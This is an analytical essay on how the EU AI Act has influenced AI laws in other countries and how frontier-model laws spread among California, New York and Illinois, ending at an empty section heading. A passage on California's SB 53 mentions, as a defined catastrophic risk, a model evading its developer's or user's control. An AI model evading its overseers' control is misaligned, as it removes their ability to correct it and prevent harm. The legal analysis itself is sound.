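The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, was the first statute to sort AI systems across the whole economy by risk. When the member states approved it, the Council of the EU said it could set a global standard. Several countries have since enacted or drafted laws with similar risk classes. Vietnam's is closest to the Act, while South Korea's keeps the main category but drops most of the burden. Japan's AI law has almost nothing in common with the Act. It is still unknown whether companies have changed their products outside Europe because of the Act, since the duties most likely to make them do so don't apply until December 2027.

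### The Act's categories

The Act's strictest category is prohibited practices. Nobody may sell or use AI in the EU to manipulate people in harmful ways, to score citizens on their social behaviour, or to predict from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. The Act also bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions.

A high-risk AI system is legal but subject to heavy duties. A system can qualify as high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already requires an independent body to check, such as a medical device, or because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. These purposes include hiring, marking exams, assessing people for credit or welfare benefits, running critical infrastructure, policing and border control. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name,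 must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is accurate and secure. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, providers can do this themselves.

The third category covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them. The Council and the Parliament added one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on how the law is taking effect. Providers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also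 test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. Lighter transparency rules cover chatbots and AI-generated content.

These rules take effect in stages.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions; marking of content from older generative systems |
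| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

An amendment of July 2026 set the last two dates, so many earlier accounts are now wrong. For example, Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that the rules for AI in hiring, credit and healthcare become fully binding in August 2026.

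*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) points out that the US state of Colorado adopted its law on high-risk AI before the EU formally adopted the AI Act. Colorado's governor signed the law on 17 May 2024, four days before the Council's final vote. But Colorado's legislators started work after the Commission had published its proposal, and American lawyers have described the state's law as influenced by it. A jurisdiction can therefore draw on another's proposal and still pass its own law first if the original spends three years in negotiation.

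### A forecast from 2022

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tried to predict which parts of the proposed Act would spread. They considered separately whether companies would follow the rules worldwide and whether other legislatures would copy them.

Companies are more likely to follow an EU rule worldwide if it affects the early stages of development. A company can cheaply add a notice to its European chatbot and leave it out elsewhere. But a robustness rule may change how the company builds the whole system, in which case selling a different version elsewhere would mean maintaining two lines of development. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought worldwide compliance was likely for some general-purpose models and for products that already had safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and machinery. They thought it was plausible for software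 that manages workers. They expected little effect on credit scoring and government systems, which companies tend to sell country by country. They also expected little effect from prohibitions, because a company that withdraws a product from Europe has no compliant version to sell elsewhere.

The forecasts about high-risk systems can't be tested until companies have to comply. Machinery was one of the products most likely to fit those forecasts, but the 2026 amendment removed it from the main high-risk regime. The Commission will instead add AI requirements to the EU's separate machinery rules.

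General-purpose models allow an earlier test of the Act's influence abroad. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice for these models in order to keep their access to the European market. Companies usually train one leading model for the whole world, so safety tests done for European regulators should also benefit users elsewhere. But the code may have changed developers' practices less than this alignment suggests. Several developers had published their own safety frameworks before the Act passed, and in May 2024 a group of them promised governments at a summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their most capable models.

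Siegmann and Anderljung identified four ways the Act could influence legislation elsewhere. Governments might use it as a blueprint, or the EU might promote it through international bodies. Companies that already complied might lobby for the same rules at home. Finally, the EU might offer trade benefits to countries with similar laws. They considered this last route implausible because the proposal contained no equivalence clauses, and the final Act has nothing like the GDPR's adequacy decisions either. Japan gained easier data transfers by changing its data protection rules, but copying the AI Act would not give its AI companies comparable access. The lack of such a benefit is probably one of the main reasons the Act has spread less than the GDPR.

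They also expected China to be more open to European influence than the US federal government, though they noted that China was already writing its own rules. They were right about the US government, which has criticised European digital regulation and has no general AI law. According to Almada, China has mostly not followed the EU either.

### Five countries compared

A government is more likely to have copied the Act if its law uses one of the Act's categories and attaches the same duties to it. Shared terms such as "risk" and "trustworthy AI" are poor evidence of copying because many governments use them.

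| Country | Status | What resembles the Act | What is missing or different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | In force since March 2026, with 12 to 18 months for existing systems to comply | High-risk class; conformity assessments; separate duties for providers and deployers | Banned acts are not a risk class |
| South Korea | In force since January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year | List of "high-impact" uses; labels on generated content; extra duties for the largest models | No bans, compulsory outside audits or fines based on turnover |
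| Peru | Detailed rules approved in September 2025 | Lists of prohibited and high-risk uses | Much weaker enforcement |
| Brazil | Bill passed the Senate in December 2024; the lower house was still considering it a year later | Prohibited and high-risk classes | Broader rights for people affected by AI |
| Japan | Fully in force since September 2025 | Almost nothing | No risk classes, bans or fines |

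Vietnam's AI law, passed in December 2025, provides the best evidence of direct borrowing. It requires providers to put machine-readable marks on audio, images and video that their systems generate. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must tell the public about generated content that could pass for real. The AI Act divides these duties in the same way, and the two legislatures are unlikely to have done so independently. Vietnam's early drafts also had the EU's top class of "unacceptable" risk, but the final law has only high, medium and low risk, and lists forbidden acts separately.

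South Korea's law applies to "high-impact" AI, though earlier bills used the term "high-risk". The category includes AI used in healthcare, energy, hiring, lending and some police work, so it overlaps heavily with Annex III of the EU's Act. Companies must manage the risks, explain results where possible and arrange human supervision. The law also sets extra safety duties for very large models, but its threshold is 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's.

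South Korea's law places a much lighter burden on companies, however. They don't need an outside audit before launching a high-impact system, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank. Fines are capped at 30 million won, which CEPA converts to about €21,000. The EU's maximum for breaching the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fixed amount alone is about 700 times the Korean cap. The Korean law also supports domestic AI companies with research funds and tax breaks. South Korea seems to have borrowed the category and adapted it to compete for investment.

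Brazil's AI bill borrows the EU AI Act's risk classes but goes further on rights. It would let people affected by an AI system ask for an explanation, challenge a decision and, in some cases, have a human review it. Almada describes this as an attempt to strengthen the European framework's protection of fundamental rights. The bill has not yet passed both houses.

Peru passed a short AI law in July 2023, before the EU had agreed its own, and added lists of prohibited and high-risk uses by decree in 2025. CEPA counts two Peruvian laws that resemble the European model, but says analysts warn that the country lacks the oversight to make them work. Laws adapted from other jurisdictions often have this problem. The EU's list of high-risk uses is easy to copy, but Peru would also need inspectors, technical standards and laboratories to enforce it.

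Under Japan's law, companies are asked to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harm and give guidance. The law has none of the EU Act's categories, because it attaches no consequences to a class of AI system. Its contents don't support counting it as evidence of European influence, as commentators sometimes do.

Emulation explains the similarities better than learning does, because the EU's high-risk rules have not yet produced any results that other countries could learn from. Norway is the closest case to coercion. It is outside the EU but belongs to the single market, and it is incorporating the Act into national law.

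CEPA concludes that the Act has few imitators. The UK, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland have preferred guidance or targeted changes to existing law. CEPA counts Canada as drafting a similar framework, but that bill had already lapsed in January 2025, when parliament was prorogued. However, CEPA published its assessment before Vietnam passed its law and Peru issued its lists. The Act now has more followers than CEPA found, although no large economy has copied it closely.

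### Shared sources

Some similarities between the AI Act and other countries' laws come from sources that the EU also used. The most important is the OECD's definition of an AI system, published in 2019 and revised in November 2023. The current version describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI with a list of programming techniques, but the final Act replaced the list with the OECD's wording, almost unchanged.

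The wording of AI definitions also helps to show which texts other countries drew on. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to a "given set" of objectives and to "real or virtual environments". In 2023 the OECD changed these phrases to "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", and the AI Act uses the newer phrases. South Korea's law refers to a given objective and to real and virtual environments, as the 2019 version did, but it also mentions inference and adaptiveness, which the OECD added in 2023. Its drafters therefore probably worked from the OECD's texts or earlier Korean bills rather than the European definition.

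Another shared source is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty adopted in May 2024. Countries outside Europe, including Canada and Japan, have signed it. Parties to the convention must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not specify which systems to ban or class as high-risk. Switzerland plans to implement it through small changes to existing laws. The EU took part in the negotiations and, as Almada notes, arguably influenced them. A country that follows the convention could therefore pick up ideas from the EU without consulting the AI Act.

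Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, treats this indirect route as one of four kinds of Brussels effect. The others are the Act's direct application to foreign companies, copying by foreign legislatures, and voluntary adoption by companies. People often confuse direct application with voluntary adoption when they discuss how businesses have responded.

### Did anyone copy China?

China regulated synthetic content before the EU. Since January 2020, Chinese rules have required people who publish audio or video made with deep learning to label it clearly. In January 2023 China extended this to a wider range of "deep synthesis" services, which had to embed technical marks in their output and visibly label anything that might mislead the public. Rules in force since September 2025 require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and make online platforms check for them. The EU's equivalent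 duties began to apply in August 2026.

Many countries now require labels on AI-generated content, including South Korea (新浪网, *韩国AI监管法规正式实施，AI产业迎来大考*, 2026). China required them earlier, but that doesn't show that the others copied it. The European Commission had already proposed requiring disclosure of deepfakes in 2021. The EU added machine-readable marks to its text after China's 2023 rules, so it could have copied that part, but by then American companies were also promising the White House that they would develop watermarks. Governments and companies everywhere were facing the same flood of convincing fakes, and marking them is an obvious response. Siegmann and Anderljung raise a similar doubt about the EU's influence here, because California had already passed a law requiring some bots to disclose that they are bots.

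Vietnam's lawmakers seem to have preferred the EU's model for labelling rules to China's, although China's rules came first. Vietnam's rules divide duties between providers and deployers, as the EU's do, while China's focus on online services and platforms. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that China's rules might spread to countries whose governments shared the Chinese Communist Party's regulatory goals, and Vietnam was an obvious candidate because it also has a communist government and borders China.

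One reason may be that China regulated recommendation algorithms, synthetic content and generative AI in separate measures, all tied to its system of internet control. A government looking for a general AI law could not easily copy them as a package.

### Companies that cite the Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation has gathered data on how 2,973 companies govern their use of AI. It found that 47% of the companies that cite the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU, Hajdari reports. The foundation sees this as a Brussels effect, though one that is "not yet broad-based".

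The number of companies behind this figure is small. Only 13% of the sample, or about 390 companies, had a formal framework for governing AI. Of these, 53% (about 205) cited the Act, and 47% of those that cited it (about 96) were based outside the EU. This last group was roughly 3% of the whole sample. About 35% of the group (34 companies) were American, and nearly 40% were information technology firms.

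The 47% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the sample is based in the EU. If 80% of the companies were based outside the EU, about 4% of those companies would cite the Act, compared with about 18% of the EU ones. The 47% would then be evidence that interest in the Act is much lower outside the EU.

A more serious problem is that many of these companies may be legally bound by the Act. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no obligation to follow it, but later explains that it applies to any organisation whose AI systems or their outputs are used in the EU. An American company that sells hiring software in Germany must comply for its German customers. If the company mentions the Act for that reason, it is preparing to obey a law that already applies to it, which is the first of Greenleaf's four effects. Bradford's de facto effect would occur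 only if the company also changed the software it sells in Texas or Japan.

A company can mention the Act in its annual report much more easily than it can change a product, and may do so to warn investors about a legal risk or to impress customers. The foundation's data come from public disclosures and survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, so they show what companies report about themselves. Even by this measure, most do little. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% carry out no AI impact assessments, and Hajdari reports that only 12.4% have a policy requiring a human to review individual AI decisions.

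Non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on having an AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data. This comparison can't show whether the Act improved their practices, because companies with large legal departments are more likely both to have these policies and to mention foreign laws.

A better test would compare the same AI product inside and outside the EU before and after the high-risk duties begin, much as Mahieu and colleagues did with data requests under the GDPR. Companies may well make separate versions for the EU. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU rules by redesigning only their European services. The writer still expects the AI Act to spread further, because its fines are larger and running several systems of AI governance would be complicated.

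### Is the Act a good model?

*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) argues that the AI Act fits a theory called experimentalist governance better than it fits the Brussels effect. In this theory, when governments face a new problem and none knows the best solution, each tries its own approach while watching the others. They copy selected parts of one another's laws and may eventually converge on what works.

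Crum gives two main reasons. Privacy and defamation law existed long before the internet, so the EU could build its digital rules on established principles, whereas the dangers of AI are much less certain. The Act also leaves many details to later standards and guidance, so other countries don't have a finished set of rules to copy. Both points fit what has happened so far. South Korea and Brazil have borrowed selectively, and the EU took its definition of AI from the OECD. There is less evidence of the mutual learning the theory also predicts. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because its own preparations were late, not because another country had found a better approach.

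Almada reaches a similar conclusion by considering what might slow the Act's spread. Many countries lack the technical and legal expertise to apply the rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The EU's powers over fundamental rights are also limited, so a company that complies with the Act may still fall short of another country's law. Other obstacles are deliberate, such as when companies lobby against the rules or governments want to develop their own approach. Almada also warns that if every country used the same concepts, those concepts could become outdated everywhere at the same time.

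CEPA blames the Act's design. The Act combines product checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law, which the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo calls a "patchwork effect". It also makes companies pay for assessments and documentation before they can earn anything from a product, while Britain and Japan let them release it first and monitor it afterwards. CEPA accepts that a serious AI accident could quickly make the Act more attractive, because it would be the most complete text available.

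In a 2024 article that Crum discusses, Almada and Anca Radu worry instead that other countries might copy the Act too readily. Product-safety law asks whether a product meets technical requirements before it goes on sale. This works well for a lift, but a hiring system could pass the same kind of check and still treat an applicant unfairly. That applicant needs a way to find out what happened and challenge it. EU data protection and equality laws provide some of this protection. A country that copied only the AI Act might believe it had protected fundamental rights when it had mainly regulated products.

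Whether this happens depends on what the borrowing country adds. Brazil's bill largely avoids the problem because it gives people rights to an explanation and a human review. Vietnam has copied the product-safety approach more closely, and its people have fewer independent courts and regulators to turn to. The worry therefore seems most justified in Vietnam, where the European model has had its clearest success.

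*Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, makes a related argument about gaps in the Act. It checked the Act against nine ways of using AI to cause harm and found that it doesn't directly cover four of them, including biological weapons and autonomous weapons, and extensively covers only state surveillance. Other EU laws or international treaties deal with many of the remaining dangers, but a country that imports the Act doesn't get those laws with it. The gaps are a good reason not to treat the Act as complete, but a weaker explanation of why few countries have copied it, since Vietnam and Peru did so despite them. The 2026 amendment has since closed one gap that Elcano criticised, by banning AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

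### The EU postpones its own rules

The EU adopted the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its recitals that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. A provider that follows the standards can presume that its system meets the Act's requirements. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both deadlines. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

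The delay will leave some systems outside the rules even after the new deadlines. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Companies therefore have an incentive to launch products before December 2027, which could further delay any effect the Act has on what they sell outside Europe.

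Critics disagree about whether the amendment went too far. When it was still a proposal, Elcano warned that narrowing the Act would damage the EU's reputation as a model. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time, because the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive. Foreign governments might conclude from the delay that the rules are unworkable, or simply that they should prepare standards before setting a deadline.

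There is little evidence that other countries have changed their laws in response to the EU's delay. South Korea is the most likely case, because it has also given companies more time. But its government announced the suspension of fines in November 2025, the same month the Commission formally proposed the EU delay. Both faced complaints that companies could not comply with rules whose details were unfinished, and those complaints are at least as likely as EU influence to explain South Korea's decision.

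Those complaints have continued in Seoul. A lawyer complained that it is unclear which companies have which duties, and that victims lack adequate procedures for redress when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend the suspension beyond January 2027, arguing that fines would cause confusion while detailed criteria were unsettled (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다*). South Korea's national AI committee has meanwhile decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

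The European delay also means that governments wanting to see how duties for high-impact AI systems work before adopting them will be able to study South Korea first. South Korea's duties began almost two years before the EU's equivalents will, although the headline of 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) refers to the Korean law as the world's second. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has already called the law a reference case for other countries. AWS has an obvious interest in promoting a law that puts guidance before penalties. Other governments will also learn little about enforcement from South Korea until companies there can be fined.

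## How do AI laws spread among US states?

California, New York and Illinois enacted nearly the same law on developers of the most powerful AI models within just over nine months. Colorado's broader law, the closest US equivalent to the EU's AI Act, never took effect. Narrower laws, such as those on imitated voices, have passed in both Republican-led and Democratic-led states. State legislatures introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Congress has passed no general AI law, but it could override many state laws with a single statute.

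### The "frontier developer"

The category began in SB 1047, a bill the California legislature passed in 2024. The bill covered AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts to propose something better, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

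SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the act's duties fall on large developers, and only they face its civil penalties.

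The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

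A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, and it can be fined for not following it. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

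New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished its own law, SB 53. But California enacted its law first, because Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the RAISE Act until 19 December. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the June text used a threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. California's vetoed bill had used the same thresholds. Hochul then negotiated an amendment, signed on 27 March 2026, that replaced most of the act with text from SB 53. New York therefore seems to have borrowed first from California's vetoed bill and then from SB 53.

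Illinois followed on 6 July 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; some duties from 2028 |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Must file ownership details with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
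| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What the states copied

The wording was almost certainly copied. All three definitions of catastrophic risk have the same thresholds, scenarios and exceptions, in the same order. New York also reproduced some of California's legislative findings, including a warning about models developed without "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly repeated California's statement of intent almost exactly, changing "Legislature" to "General Assembly".

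California's definition of an AI model follows the OECD's 2023 wording, and New York copied that definition along with the rest of the text. Illinois instead used the definition of AI from its own Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act.

New York's version is stricter than California's in several places. California asks developers to describe how they approach catastrophic risk, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle it. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, and large developers pay for it. Each large developer must file a disclosure statement every two years, and a private company's statement must list anyone who owns 5% or more of the company.

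Illinois took the 72-hour deadline and disclosure statement from New York and whistleblower protection from California. It then added yearly audits by an independent third party, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its most significant departure. In the version the Illinois Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings, and the developer must publish a redacted report.

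Illinois was the first state to enact this audit requirement, but California and New York had both considered one and dropped it before their laws were final. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits, starting only in 2030 so that the small auditing industry had time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act also required audits.

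The states cannot have been learning from each other's results, because SB 53 had been in force for five days when New York's amendment was introduced, and California's first annual report on safety incidents is not due until January 2027. Emulation and deliberate coordination are better explanations. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three laws were intended to fit together. Campaign groups may also have helped, since they can take a bill's text from one state to another. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) names three organisations behind the bill, including the youth-led group Encode.

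A federal threat may also have encouraged New York to match California. Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws. His main complaint was that fifty states would have fifty sets of rules, and using California's text weakened that complaint. It also made compliance easier, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out, and New York could have used the text for that reason alone.

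### How three states can set national practice

Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, so few developers could afford to leave all three. New York's act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating in the state, so a developer cannot avoid the act just by moving its headquarters elsewhere.

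Developers also can't easily limit compliance to three states, since they usually offer the same model everywhere and people in any state can read a safety framework published online. The GW Regulatory Studies Center therefore expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard for all their customers. This is the de facto Brussels effect within one country, which Americans earlier called the California effect, after the state's car emission rules.

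It is less certain how much the laws have changed developers' practices. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so for them the law mostly makes a voluntary practice mandatory. The Illinois audits should be a better test, because a developer cannot have its risk management audited for Illinois alone. Developers can easily limit ownership filings and fees to the states that require them.

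### Colorado's law on high-risk systems

Colorado's 2024 act regulated AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care and other necessities. It required developers and users of these high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The legislature failed to agree on amendments in its regular 2025 session, then postponed the act's start date from February to 30 June 2026.

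The AI company xAI sued, and the US Justice Department brought its own challenge. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May, before the court had decided whether the act was lawful, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

Colorado's new law drops the "high-risk" category. It covers automated decision-making technology that materially influences consequential decisions about people, and focuses on notice, documentation and consumer rights (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). It also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)). It is due to take effect in January 2027, unless xAI's case delays it.

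Colorado had postponed its AI law months before Trump's December 2025 order, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center credits with rolling the law back. The order probably hastened the rollback, but competition between states was already a factor. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) reports that many in the industry had warned that technology companies would avoid doing business in Colorado.

No other state put a close copy of Colorado's act into force. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. Part of the reason may be that Colorado's act would have reached employers, landlords, banks and hospitals across the state, while the frontier laws bind a few very rich companies, most of them in California. Employers, landlords, banks and hospitals are organised to lobby in every state capital. Colorado was also too small a market to set a national standard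 by itself, so it took on the burden of going first with little prospect that other states would share it.

### Voices and companion chatbots

Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act in March 2024 to protect people from AI imitations of their voices, an issue that matters to Nashville's music industry. The state already gave people a property right in their name and likeness. The act extended that right to their voice, including simulations of it, and allowed lawsuits against those who distribute tools designed mainly to produce unauthorised imitations.

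By the end of 2024 at least four states (Tennessee, Illinois, California and New York) had new laws on digital imitations of a person's voice or likeness. The last three all passed a contract rule that Tennessee's ELVIS Act lacks, which suggests that they did not simply copy Tennessee. Under this rule, a clause letting a company use a digital replica in place of a performer's own work is unenforceable if it does not describe the intended uses specifically enough and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had campaigned for protection of this kind after its 2023 strike. The three states therefore resemble one another at least partly because they had a common source, which is another instance of Galton's problem.

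The first laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, came a year later, when New York and California each passed one in 2025. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users every three hours that the chatbot is not human, though California's three-hour rule applies to users known to be minors. The shared interval suggests that the drafters of one law had seen the other. Members of Congress had introduced five major chatbot bills by June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

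### What predicts which states act?

Statistical research on state AI laws is new. In a 2024 study, Srinivas Parinandi and co-authors reported that Democratic and more liberal legislators were more likely to support AI bills that protect consumers. No state had a frontier AI law at the time, and estimates based on the first few states to adopt a policy often change as more states adopt it.

The laws passed since then only partly fit the partisan pattern. Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in all three states with frontier laws, and Republicans did in the four states that have ruled out legal personality for AI. These two categories have each stayed within one party's states so far, as DellaVigna and Kim's results for the 2010s would suggest. But voice protection passed in Republican Tennessee and Democratic California in the same year, and Colorado's act did not survive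 even though Democrats controlled the state.

Three frontier laws are far too few for an event history model. For now, comparing their texts is more informative because it shows which statute the drafters worked from, though not why they chose it.

### Federal preemption

Congress can preempt state laws by passing a federal law that conflicts with them or by barring states from regulating a subject. Preemption would stop a legal category from spreading if Congress didn't replace it, but the category would become national if Congress adopted the states' version.

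In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a broad moratorium on state AI laws, originally set at ten years, from a budget bill. That November, House Republicans considered reviving preemption through the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*), but this effort also failed.

The president then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The civil liberties group EPIC replied that the commission has no power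 to preempt state law, and has said much the same of the president, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's position on the order is well supported, because an executive order can direct federal lawyers and attach some conditions to grants but cannot repeal a state statute. An agency can sometimes preempt state law, but only with authority from Congress.

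The most developed proposal in Congress would write the states' category into federal law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that borrowed heavily from the three state laws and would have blocked state regulation of AI model development for three years. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, keeps the 10^26 threshold, defines catastrophic risk similarly, and requires annual audits, as Illinois does.

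The bill would also add a new tier for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. These companies would need continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

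In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the targets, although "new" could be read to exempt existing laws. States could still regulate how businesses use AI and protect children, so most chatbot and voice laws would probably remain in force.

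The states prepared for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three acts let developers meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. California also preempted any city or county rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted since the start of 2025.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act was before House committees in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*) and will lapse in January if this Congress does not pass it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), but Trump can veto what they pass. Any preemption law will therefore need support from both parties, as *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung 2026) argued before the election.

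### State experiments or one national rule?

Supporters of a national rule say that separate state laws are costly to follow and slow innovation. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes Senator Marsha Blackburn as wanting "one federal rulebook". This complaint is less persuasive about the frontier laws, because a developer that meets the Illinois rules will have done most of what California and New York require. It is more persuasive about the many other state laws, which use different definitions and often apply to smaller businesses.

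National rules also have advantages unrelated to cost. If three states set the standard for the whole country, people in the other 47 live under rules made by legislators they did not elect. The federal government also has better intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks than any state emergency office.

The case for state laws rests largely on Congress's failure to act. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that states had been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled. He objected that the June draft would make federal standards a maximum for state legislation rather than a minimum. A federal maximum is particularly risky for AI because a rule that Congress sets in 2027 may be out of date by 2029 and hard to amend.

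States can also try different rules and compare the results, but only if the rules stay in force long enough. California's first public report on safety incidents is due in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029. A federal law that displaced all three states' rules in 2027 would end the comparison before the New York and Illinois reports were due. Congress would still learn from its own audits, but it would not learn whether requiring incident reports within 72 hours works better than allowing 15 days.

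Trahan's compromise, in a revised summary of 19 November, is "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective, which is easy when a state copies the federal rules and shortens a deadline, but harder when it requires faster incident reports but no audit.

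## Where are the next legal categories for AI likely to appear?

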